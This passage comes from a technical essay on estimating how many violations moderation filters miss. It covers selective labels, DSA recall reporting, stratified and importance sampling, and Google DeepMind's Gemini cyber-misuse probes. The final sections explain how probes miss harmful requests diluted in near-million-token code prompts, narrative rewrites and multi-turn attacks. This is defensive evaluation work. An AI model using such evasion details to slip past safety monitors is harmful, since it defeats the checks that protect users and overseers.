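Some testers cap the largest weights, which reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the filter example, a cap of 50 would cut the average estimated number of misses from 200 to 100 and raise the old filter's estimated recall to about 89%. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that finds low-quality content and uses capped weights. Reviewers check the items that a model escalates and a sample of those that it passes. The system records how each label was produced and the item's chance of being audited, so that evaluators can weight the labels.

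Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when such a model retrains on its own apparent errors. If the retrained model passed the half of the content with the lowest scores, it would miss 72% of all low-quality items, compared with 16% after retraining on a random sample. Passing a random half would miss only about 50%. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to distorted labels, which is another reason to be careful with hard cases collected from a review queue.

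A developer who only needs to know which filter is better can avoid much of this noise by labelling everything that either filter flags. The developer can run the new filter on live traffic without acting on its decisions, which is called shadow deployment. If one filter catches 800 harmful items and the other catches 850, out of an unknown total H, their recalls are 800/H and 850/H. The ratio is 850/800, or about 1.06, whatever H is. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used this design to compare three screening tests.

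If the new filter also has an FPR of 1%, this method requires at most about 1,120 extra labels, slightly more than the 1% audit requires. If the labels are right, it always ranks the two filters correctly on this stream, while the audit does so 73% of the time.

This comparison does not measure either filter's recall, because both filters miss 70 harmful items. Without those items, the old filter appears to catch 86% of harmful items and the new one 91%. The cervical screening researchers could also estimate absolute rates because they considered disease very unlikely in women who tested negative on all three tests. That assumption would be risky for safety filters, which may miss the same kinds of harmful content, so a developer would still need to audit some items that neither filter flags.

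### When the reason for a review is missing from the data

Weighting can also fail when every item has some chance of being labeled. Suppose that instead of auditing at random, reviewers label the unflagged items that users report, but the system does not store the reports. Users report 30% of the 200 harmful items and 1% of the 98,010 harmless ones, so reviewers label about 1,040 items, 60 of them harmful.

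A tester who knows only that 1.06% of unflagged items have labels would give each labeled item a weight of about 94. The 60 labeled harmful items would then count as nearly 5,700 misses instead of 200, and the old filter's estimated recall would be 12% instead of 80%. The weights are wrong because harmful items were 30 times as likely as harmless ones to get a label.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied a medical version of this problem that can reverse a model's ranking of patients. They trained three models on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had all undergone catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had neither catheterization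 nor a stress test, the same models' AUCs for predicting major cardiac events within 30 days were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing.

The proposed explanation is that some heart disease does not show on an ECG. Doctors order catheterization for a patient with a normal ECG mainly when symptoms or blood tests worry them, so patients with normal ECGs who have the procedure are often ill. A model given only the ECG can learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease, which is wrong for most other patients.

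The drop in AUC does not prove this, because the AUCs for the two groups were calculated for different outcomes. For a model trained to detect unstable angina, which may not show on an ECG, Schubert and colleagues also report results for the same outcome, 30-day events, in both groups. The AUC was 0.402 among catheterized patients and 0.310 among untested ones. The model was already worse than guessing on this outcome before the population changed, so the change of outcome may explain part of the failure.

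Their simulation gives clearer evidence about weighting because the true selection probabilities are known. Whether a patient was tested depended on the model's input and on a clinical signal missing from that input. A model trained only on tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among untested patients. Weighting the training patients by their chance of being tested, estimated from the model's input alone, did not change the AUC. Weighting by the true probabilities, which included the clinical signal, raised it to 0.638. The simulation used these weights in training, but weights that omit a cause of selection would bias a test score for the same reason.

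Moderation could produce a similar reversal. If reviewers open bland messages only when they already suspect the account, many of the bland messages they label will be harmful. A classifier that reads only the text could then score well by flagging bland messages, and weights based on the text would not correct the score.

Corbin and colleagues add randomness to the system so that they don't have to model the reasons for selection. In their simulated hospital, the software withholds a random 5% of its alerts, and each test whose alert was withheld gets a weight of 20. The weighted AUC matched the true one on average, though it became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. Withholding a safety filter's blocks could expose people to harm, but a random audit of unflagged items only requires someone to read what the filter has already let through. The system should record which labels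 came from the audit and which came from user reports, because only the audited items have a known chance of selection.

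## Estimating how many rare violations a moderation system misses

A random audit of the items a filter let through gives an unbiased estimate of how many violations it missed, but the audit needs very many labels if misses are rare. Large platforms in the European Union now have to publish figures that depend on such an estimate.

### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that these indicators should be precision and recall. They treat each false positive as an interference with someone's freedom of expression and each miss as a failure to protect people from discrimination.

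Accuracy is a poor measure of how many rare violations a system misses. Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) requires providers to report accuracy, precision and recall for each automated system. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. The instructions for the figures call for each provider to describe its own method, but don't specify a sampling method, sample size or margin of error.

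They also ask for recall "for automatically removed content". Read literally, this would always be 100%, because a system has no misses among the items it removed. A platform therefore has to decide what other content to include. Wei and colleagues had already identified two test sets that the law seems to allow, one drawn from everything visible on the platform and one drawn only from content that users have reported.

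### What the platforms reported

The first reports in the new format covered July to December 2025 and were due in late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures from eight platforms. The last column below follows from the other three and is not in the paper.

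| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | about 75% |
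| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | about 1% |

For every violation in the test data, a classifier with recall R and precision P makes an average of 1 − R misses and R(1/P − 1) false alarms. With X's figures, these add up to about 0.0155 errors per violation. Errors make up 1.16% of all items, so violations must make up about 0.0116/0.0155, or 75%, of the test data.

Violations surely do not make up three quarters of the posts on X or nearly all the videos on TikTok. The most likely explanation is that these platforms measured recall on content that a filter or a user had already flagged, which tends to inflate the measured recall. Facebook's 52% may therefore come from a harder test than X's 98.65%, and does not necessarily mean that Facebook's filter is worse.

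This calculation assumes that a platform's accuracy, precision and recall figures describe the same data. Snapchat's figures cannot, because a classifier with its reported precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate on any data, and Snapchat reports a lower accuracy. Snapchat may have averaged several classifiers or used different data for different metrics, and other platforms may have done the same.

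YouTube's recall of 0.15% could mean that automation catches almost nothing, or that YouTube counts every violation caught by other means as a miss for the automated system. For ads, it reported a recall of 99.96%. Differences in recall between platforms reflect how they define it more than how well their filters work.

### How many labels a random sample needs

Estimating precision takes fairly little labeling because the tester only needs to label a random sample of flagged items. If 90% of flags are correct, 2,000 labels give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

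Recall also requires the number of misses. Let C be the number of violations the system caught, N the number of items it did not flag, and p the share of those unflagged items that are violations. Then

recall = C / (C + pN).

The platform knows N and can work out C from its precision, so the difficult part is p. (Wei and colleagues call p the false negative rate, but it is a share of unflagged items, not of violations. Its usual name is the false omission rate.)

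Suppose the tester labels n random unflagged items. Each is a miss with probability p, so the share of misses in the sample has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, or CV (coefficient of variation):

CV = √((1 − p)/(np)), so n = (1 − p)/(p × CV²).

If one unflagged item in 1,000 is a violation, a relative standard error of 10% requires 0.999/(0.001 × 0.01), or about 100,000 labels. Wei and colleagues give nearly the same number, 95,941, for a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many labels.

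When p is small, the formula is approximately np = 1/CV², where np is the expected number of misses in the sample. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 misses, and 20% requires about 25. For a given p, the tester needs about the same number of labels for a million unflagged items as for a billion.

The breakdown by language matters much more, because each language needs its own sample. With 24 official languages and a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 in each, random sampling would require about 2.3 million labels every six months to get intervals of plus or minus 20%. Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24 languages, X reported them for seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead.

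If the estimated number of misses is off by a small relative error c, the estimate of recall R is off by only about R(1 − R)c. At a recall of 80%, a 10% error in the number of misses changes recall by about 1.6 percentage points. Recall is therefore easier to estimate when it is very high or very low, but the tester does not know in advance whether it is.

### Stratified sampling by classifier score

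Wei and colleagues propose stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels. A classifier scores every unflagged item. The tester divides the items into groups, or strata, by score and labels a random sample from each. If stratum h contains a share W_h of the unflagged items, and a share p̂_h of its sample are violations, the estimate is

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h.

This is inverse-probability weighting with one weight per stratum. Poor scores make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, because people supply the labels and the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

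How noisy it is also depends on how the tester divides the labels between strata. The variance of the estimate is

Σ W_h² σ_h² / n_h,

where n_h is the number of labels in stratum h and σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is the standard deviation of the labels there. One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². In the best allocation this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the tester could do better by moving a label from one stratum to another. The number of labels must therefore be proportional to W_hσ_h:

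n_h = n × W_hσ_h / Σ W_kσ_k,

where the sum runs over all strata. Large strata get more labels, and so do strata that mix violations with harmless items.

The tester does not know σ_h in advance, so Wei and colleagues first label a small pilot sample in each stratum. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot so that the calculation still assigns labels to a stratum whose pilot contained no violations. They recommend strata with equal numbers of items.

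In a simulation on the news comments, where 4.1% of the comments that passed the keyword filter were toxic, the best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling. The strata came from RoBERTa, a language model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on about 11,000 other comments from the same source. This is probably a favourable case, because a language model can easily spot many insults that a list of ten keywords misses. A platform's real filter is likely to be much stronger, and the violations it misses may be almost as hard for a second classifier to detect.

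Wei and colleagues then estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities, using a classifier trained on a seventh. They calculated that stratification would save 15% to 42% of the labels. Their recall estimates ranged from 10% in a politics forum to 84% in a legal advice forum. These are upper bounds, because the removed comments were not available and the researchers counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. The legal forum also removes many comments for being off topic, so its estimate is probably far too high.

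The published intervals also look too narrow. For the legal forum, the estimate that 1.5% of visible comments were attacks came from 400 labels, so it corresponds to six comments. The published 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75% corresponds to five to seven. An ordinary binomial interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%, and stratification would not make it five times narrower. With that wider interval, the recall estimate would run from about 70% to 93%, compared with the published 81% to 86%, even before any correction for off-topic removals.

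### A million unflagged items and 2,000 labels

Suppose a filter leaves a million items unflagged, about 1,000 of them violations, and the tester can label 2,000 items. A random sample of that size contains two violations on average and none 14% of the time. The resulting estimate of the number of missed violations has a relative standard error of about 71%.

Now the tester uses a classifier's scores to split the items into the top-scoring 1%, which is 10,000 items, and the other 990,000. If the classifier ranks the misses well, the top stratum might contain 900 of them and the rest 99. The violation rates are then 9% and 0.01%, and the two values of W_hσ_h are

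0.01 × √(0.09 × 0.91) = 0.0029 and 0.99 × √(0.0001 × 0.9999) = 0.0099.

The best allocation therefore puts about 22% of the labels in the top stratum. The standard error of p̂ is then the sum of the two values divided by √2,000, or about 0.00029, which is 29% of the true rate.

If the classifier is less good at ranking the misses, they might split 500 and 495.

| | 900 misses in the top 1%, 99 in the rest | 500 misses in the top 1%, 495 in the rest |
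|---|---|---|
| Labels in the top 1% | 449 | 179 |
| Labels in the rest | 1,551 | 1,821 |
| Relative error, random sample | 71% | 71% |
| Relative error, best strata | 29% | 55% |
| Labels needed for 10%, best strata | about 16,000 | about 60,000 |

If the filter caught 4,000 violations, its true recall is about 80%. Changing the estimated number of misses by one standard error in either direction gives a recall of 70% to 93% with the random sample, 76% to 85% with the good ranking, and 72% to 90% with the weaker one.

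The weaker ranking still puts half of the misses in 1% of the items, so most people would consider the classifier useful. But the other half are spread among the remaining 990,000 items at a rate of 1 in 2,000. The tester has to sample that stratum at random to find a rare event, and nearly all the error in the estimate comes from doing so.

The standard error also doesn't show how uneven the possible results are. Each miss the tester finds in the large stratum adds more than 500 to the estimated total. Similarly, a single high-weight miss would have changed Redwood's estimate for its story filter.

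| Misses found in the large stratum | Chance, 900/99 split | Average estimate | Chance, 500/495 split | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 900 | 40% | 500 |
| 1 | 13% | about 1,540 | 37% | about 1,040 |
| 2 or more | 1% | about 2,180 or more | 23% | about 1,590 or more |

With the good ranking, the tester will usually find no misses in the large stratum and will report about 900 in total, which is only 10% too low. With the weaker ranking, the tester will find no misses in that stratum 40% of the time, and the estimate will then be about half the true number. The usual variance formula also understates the uncertainty, because it treats a stratum with no observed misses as having no variance. In the weaker-ranking case, the tester would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 180 to 820 misses when the true number is 995.

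A better calculation would put an upper limit on the number of misses in the large stratum. If a random sample of n items contains no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. With 1,821 labels in a stratum of 990,000 items, that limit is about 1,600 misses, in addition to those in the first stratum. The tester could then report about 500 misses in the top 1% and between 0 and about 1,600 in the rest.

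The method's basic weakness is that it uses a score to find the failures of a filter that also relies on a score. If the tester uses the filter's own scores, the top stratum contains the violations it nearly caught, and those it scored as clearly harmless are in the large stratum. A separate classifier helps only if it detects violations that the filter misses. It may well do so for ordinary mistakes, but both could give low scores to text that an attacker has disguised.

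### Choosing each item by its score

A tester can also skip strata and give each item its own probability of selection. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021) developed such a method in *Low-Shot Validation* for image classifiers that detect rare categories, which make up at most 0.1% of the images. It estimates a classifier's F1 score in repeated rounds.

1. Use the labels collected so far to fit a curve that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities that an item is truly positive. The curve can never fall as the score rises.
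2. Among items the classifier rejected, make the chance of selection proportional to the square root of that probability. A different formula covers the items it accepted.
3. Label a new batch, starting with ten items and doubling each time. Apply importance weights to the labels and update the estimate.

The square root comes from the rule for allocating labels between strata. When p_h is small, σ_h is close to √p_h, so the ideal number of labels per item rises with the square root of the chance that the item is a violation. An item with a 9% chance is selected 30 times as often as one with a 0.01% chance. The first step is included because neural networks' raw scores are often poor estimates of probability, particularly for rare categories.

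Poms and colleagues report that their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing approaches. With as few as 100 labels, the variance of the estimated F1 was 0.005, a standard deviation of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates from random test sets of 50,000 images, which would contain about 50 examples of a typical category, still had a standard deviation of about 0.055. Because the method records each item's chance of selection, labels chosen to test one model can be reused for others. They worked fairly well for two similar models, with at most twice the mean squared error.

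The savings may not carry over to moderation. F1 combines recall with precision, and precision is much easier to estimate. The method also samples only the highest-scoring items, up to a limit that starts at a few times the number the classifier flagged and grows each round. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample misses but found that it reduced noise far more than it increased bias. That tradeoff is reasonable for photographs of a rare bird, but in moderation, people may alter violations to get low scores, which could keep them out of the sample.

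For a safety filter, the same limit could hide the most important failures. In the 500/495 example, if the limit never extended beyond the top 1%, the estimate would settle at 500 misses however many labels the tester bought. The calculated standard error would keep shrinking even though the estimate was wrong. A tester who uses the method should therefore give every unflagged item some chance of selection, even if that makes the estimate noisier.

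### Finding violations to train on

Developers also use classifier scores to find rare examples for training, which requires a different sample. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI did this in 2022 for the classifier behind its moderation service. In each round, the current model scored a large random sample of production traffic. Items were then selected for human labeling in three ways: at random, from those scoring above a threshold, and from those scoring near 0.5, where the model was least certain. The team then adjusted the mix to make it more varied.

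This kind of selection is called active learning. About 40% of the items it selected were undesired in some way, compared with 3.4% of random ones. Hateful content that included threats or calls for violence made up 0.67% of the selected items, 22 times its 0.03% share of random ones. At those rates, a batch of 2,000 selected items would contain about 13 examples, while a random batch of the same size would more often than not contain none.

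Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection. Starting from 6,000 labelled public examples, they ran three rounds with each method, adding about 2,000 items per round from a pool of 500,000. Active learning gave larger gains in all eight categories, and they reported an improvement of up to tenfold for rare ones. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, unlike the AUC used earlier, depends on prevalence.

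OpenAI scored the models on a separate validation set of about 5,500 items, which it described only as samples from production traffic. If OpenAI drew these at random, the set would contain only one or two examples of threatening hate and about five of self-harm, too few for a reliable score. If OpenAI enriched the set with violations, the scores would be more stable, but the precision would not match precision in production. In either case, the comparison between the two ways of choosing training data may hold, but it does not show how many violations the deployed classifier missed. OpenAI withheld its production test set for privacy and legal reasons and published results on public data instead.

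OpenAI's check on its annotators had a related gap. For each category, auditors reviewed ten random items that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model had given a probability above 50% of being undesired. The second group gave an estimate of the annotators' recall, but it could not include violations that both the annotators and the model had missed.

Cohen (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork*, uses a simplified mathematical setting to compare estimating the probability of a rare event with finding one quickly. The best sampling design is generally different for each, because estimation has to concentrate on the kinds of event that account for most of the probability, while a search can target any kind.

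In the earlier example, a developer looking for training data would use all 2,000 labels on the top-ranked 1% of items. This would find about 180 misses with the good ranking and 100 with the weaker one, compared with about 41 and 10 under the best design for estimation. But the developer could not tell from these labels whether the other 990,000 items contained 99 misses or 10,000.

A developer can use one labelling budget for both training and testing. OpenAI's random procedure gave every item in the pool some chance of selection, so the labels could in principle be used to estimate recall if the system recorded each item's overall chance of being selected. The developer would also have to set aside a random share of the labelled items for testing before training begins.

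## Google's cyber-misuse probes across nine test conditions

Even a large random sample of chatbot traffic may contain no prompts that hide a request for cyberattack help in a million tokens of code. A developer who wants to test a classifier on such prompts before release has to build them. Google DeepMind did this for probes that read the activations of its Gemini language model and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026 it reported how 13 probes performed under nine conditions, alongside three Gemini models that it prompted to classify the same inputs. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in its public Gemini products.

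### What the nine conditions contain

Four of the conditions consist of harmless prompts and measure the false positive rate (FPR). The other five consist of attacks and measure the false negative rate (FNR).

| Condition | Contents | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | everyday chat and coding requests | 1,206 | 33,132 |
| Ordinary long prompts | coding requests wrapped in code repositories | none | 812 |
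| Short hard negatives | harmless questions about security | none listed | 149 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | synthetic security conversations that stay harmless | none listed | 61 |
| Short attacks | harmful requests chosen and labelled by security experts | 1,928 | 431 |
| Long attacks | harmful requests wrapped in code repositories | none | 231 |
| Multi-turn attacks | synthetic conversations that turn malicious | 41 | 259 |
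| Public jailbreaks | short attacks altered by known methods | none | 17,108 |
| Narrative attacks | short attacks rewritten as stories | none | 431 |

The test counts for hard negatives and for short, long and multi-turn attacks are inferred from the published error rates. Google's appendix gives larger numbers for the three kinds of attack. For example, it lists 1,718 long attacks for testing, but it also reports that Google removed 1,711 of the 2,147 it had built because the underlying request appeared in the training data. That leaves 436 for validation and testing together, and nearly all the published miss rates for long attacks correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231.

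Google used different kinds of ordinary short prompts for training, validation and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. The validation prompts excluded coding requests, while the test prompts were all coding requests. Google set each probe's threshold on the validation data and wanted that data to differ in kind from the test data. Coding requests look more like hacking requests than ordinary chat does, so a threshold that rarely flags chat might flag too much code. A developer faces the same risk when traffic changes after release.

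For the hard negatives, security experts selected harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. Without these, a probe could do well by flagging any mention of hacking, much as a prompt-attack probe can learn which dataset a prompt came from.

The other conditions are less independent of development. Long attacks and jailbreaks appear in both the validation and test data, and Google seems to have built them the same way for both. It trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Google trained most of the probes only on short prompts and a few multi-turn ones, but still used long prompts to choose the versions and thresholds. The results therefore describe conditions that were missing from training but that Google had foreseen.

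### How realistic are the long prompts?

Google built each ordinary long prompt around a coding request. It had Gemini name public code repositories on related subjects, kept those with permissive licences, and added them before or after the request until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. These prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. For the attacks, Google placed a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

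This method gives every prompt a known label and lets the tester control its length. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, notes that synthetic texts are easy to control but reflect actual use less well than real texts, whose length is hard to vary. In *100-LongBench*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) criticise some tests that hide a short passage in a long text as too synthetic to represent how people use language models.

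The choice of surrounding text can change test results considerably. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short labelled passages in Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations on the combined text. As the total length grew from about 250 words to 32,000, average recall on harmful passages fell from 76% to 25%. When they filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution by harmless text, with a smaller effect from length itself.

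Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on six guardrails with other kinds of filler. At 32,000 words, the guardrails caught 49% of harmful passages surrounded by code but 27% of those surrounded by real chatbot conversations. Recall was already higher in code at 250 words (84% against 69%), and it fell by less as the text grew longer (35 points against 41). If Google's probes behave similarly, a test that uses only code could underestimate how often they miss attacks in long conversations.

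The position of the harmful text may also matter. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random and asked three language models to pick out the harmful ones. The models generally found harmful sentences more reliably when they came at the beginning of the input. Google tried three positions but reported only a combined figure. Its long attacks also keep the harmful request in one piece, but a real attacker might spread a malicious task across many files.

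The largest gap in Google's test conditions is between its short attacks, which have fewer than 10,000 tokens, and its long prompts, which have close to a million. The results therefore cannot show at what length a probe begins to fail. Many real long prompts, such as a report or a single code project, presumably fall in that gap.

Still, few studies of probes test long inputs at all. David and Fomin, for example, used only chat-style prompts.

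### Averages miss long attacks and maxima flag harmless code

A probe has to combine the activations at every token into one score for the prompt. The simplest way is to score each token and take the mean. Suppose a harmful request contains 50 tokens that each score 1, and every other token scores 0. In a 200-token prompt the mean is 0.25. In a 900,000-token prompt it is about 0.00006, which would be very hard to distinguish from a harmless prompt's score.

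An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others. If v_j is the score of token j and s_j measures how relevant the probe rates it, the combined score is

Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j),

where both sums run over all tokens. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 100 times the weight of any other token. The combined score is then 0.97 in the 200-token prompt, 0.33 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 0.006 in one of 900,000. The learned weights help a lot with short prompts but cannot make up for so much harmless text.

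Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution, because harmless tokens can't lower the score. But each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a 200-token prompt would trigger a false alarm 0.02% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time.

The probe that Google selected for further experiments combines the two methods. It computes an attention-weighted average over each ten-token window and takes the highest. A short harmful passage can fill a whole window, while a single odd token affects the score less than it would with a plain maximum.

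The table gives the error rates for four probes and two prompted models. The "maximum" column is for an attention probe in which Google replaced the average with a maximum after training.

| Condition | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Windowed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
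| Ordinary long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.2% | 3.3% | 70.5% | 11.5% | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Long | 99.1% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
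| Public jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Narrative | 47.6% | 43.4% | 3.9% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| **Google's combined score** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 21.93% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 3.71% |

The attention probe misses 43 of 431 short attacks, and the windowed probe misses 37. On long attacks, the attention probe misses 203 of 231, while the windowed probe misses 7. A developer who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer either probe. The long and short attacks are based on different requests, but that could hardly explain a difference this large.

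Poor training may partly explain the mean probe's results. In a separate comparison on public datasets, Google's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, while a standard logistic regression on the same kind of data reached about 0.95. Google attributes the gap to training settings it had tuned for much larger probes. A better-trained mean probe might catch more jailbreaks, but averaging over a million tokens would still dilute the signal from a short request.

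The maximum probe caught all 231 long attacks, so its true miss rate on prompts like these is probably below about 1.3%. But it flagged 357 of the 812 ordinary long prompts (44%). A probe that Google trained with the maximum from the start missed 0.4% of long attacks and flagged only 7.8% of ordinary long prompts. A larger version of the same design flagged 82%, so this approach seems unreliable. A probe that keeps a running average, as in Anthropic's low-compute monitors, missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 75% of the multi-turn hard negatives.

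Google also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts, so the design can handle long inputs if the training data include them. Including them made training 22 times as expensive, partly because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

In an earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how to combine tokens. They trained probes on synthetic prompts to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. On six outside datasets, attention and mean probes did better overall than probes that use a maximum. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its text. A request for help with hacking, by contrast, can be a single sentence,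 and Google hid such requests in much longer passages of harmless text. The best way to combine tokens therefore depends on the kind of harm and the length of the prompts, and a ranking from one test set may not hold on another.

McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of dilution. The probe's score fell when they put a request for ways to harass people after a request for a travel itinerary. Their main test sets probably contained few difficult cases of this kind, because they had removed every item whose stakes GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence. Their probes averaged an AUC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

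### A combined score that hides a failing condition

Google needed one number for setting thresholds and comparing classifiers. Its formula gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 to false alarms on hard negatives and 5 to missed attacks. The published scores match a calculation that averages the error rates within each of these three groups and then applies the weights:

score = (50 × ordinary prompts flagged + 2 × hard negatives flagged + 5 × attacks missed) / 57.

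| | Weight | Attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts flagged (average) | 50 | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Hard negatives flagged (average) | 2 | 6.7% | 20.1% |
| Attacks missed (average) | 5 | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Combined score | | 3.5% | 3.7% |

The attention probe scores slightly better than Flash-Lite even though it misses 88% of long attacks. Long attacks are one of five conditions in a group with 5/57 of the total weight, so they account for only 1/57 of the score. Missing every long attack would add 1.75 percentage points to a probe's score, the same as flagging 4% of ordinary long prompts. If the attention probe had missed only 10% of long attacks, its score would have been about 2.2%, the best of any probe.

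With the same error rates and nominal weights, the ranking of these two classifiers depends on whether the weights are applied to each condition separately, as Google's formula specifies. That method would give scores of about 7.3% for the attention probe and 6.7% for Flash-Lite, because there are five attack conditions and only two with ordinary prompts.

Google justifies the weights by saying that attacks are very rare and that the classifier should almost never flag an ordinary prompt but may occasionally flag hard negatives. The weights combine the prevalence of attacks with how bad each kind of error is. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, weighting the FPR on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the FNR treats one missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as one false alarm. If one in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights imply a ratio of about 100. Someone who disagrees with the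 weights may therefore disagree about prevalence, harm, or both.

Google originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let through too many attacks. An appendix reports the results under the original weights, which make failures on particular kinds of attack even harder to see in the combined score. The attention probe missed 92% of long attacks but scored 0.94%, matching Gemini 2.5 Pro and beating Gemini 2.5 Flash, which has the best score under the final weights. The mean probe missed all the long attacks and 93% of the multi-turn ones, but still scored better than Flash-Lite.

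Averaging the five attack conditions equally also assumes that one attack in five is nearly a million tokens long. That share may be far too high for current traffic. But attackers can choose how long their prompts are, and once they discovered that long prompts worked, they might use mostly those. The attention probe's miss rate would then be close to 88% instead of the 36% average.

Google used a different kind of score when it searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve a measured result. The search tried about 2,500 designs. Google multiplied each error rate by a weight and used the largest product as the score, so good results in other conditions could not offset a very bad result in one. Applied to the published test results, that rule gives about 3.5 for the attention probe, 2.2 for Flash-Lite and 1.4 for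 the windowed probe. The first two figures come from missed long attacks.

A worst-case score still depends on its weights, and it can be noisy when a condition has few items. A developer can also set a maximum error rate for each condition. Google tried hard limits on false positives but found the results confusing, because a tiny change in a probe's error rate could move it across a limit. Publishing the rates for every condition, as Google did, at least lets readers apply their own limits.

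### Sending uncertain prompts to a larger model

Google also tested a cascade that sends a prompt to a prompted Gemini model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Outside that range, the score is confident enough to use alone. To find the best thresholds for each budget, Google started by sending every prompt to Gemini and then moved prompts to the probe, beginning with those that added the least error for each call saved.

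The best combination used the windowed probe and sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had a lower combined error than either model alone, at a small fraction of the cost of running Flash on every prompt. But the error bars are wide and most overlap, so Google advises caution about the ranking of the options. Google also chose the best thresholds by trying many on the test data, which tends to make the result look slightly too good.

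The error bars for probes show how much the score would vary if Google repeated the 100 training runs and again kept the one that did best on validation data, while those for prompted models show the uncertainty from the limited number of test items. The probes' error bars therefore leave out the noise from having only 61 multi-turn hard negatives. None of the error bars account for kinds of traffic outside the nine conditions.

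The choice of probe still matters in a cascade. If the first stage were the attention probe, most long attacks might never reach Gemini.

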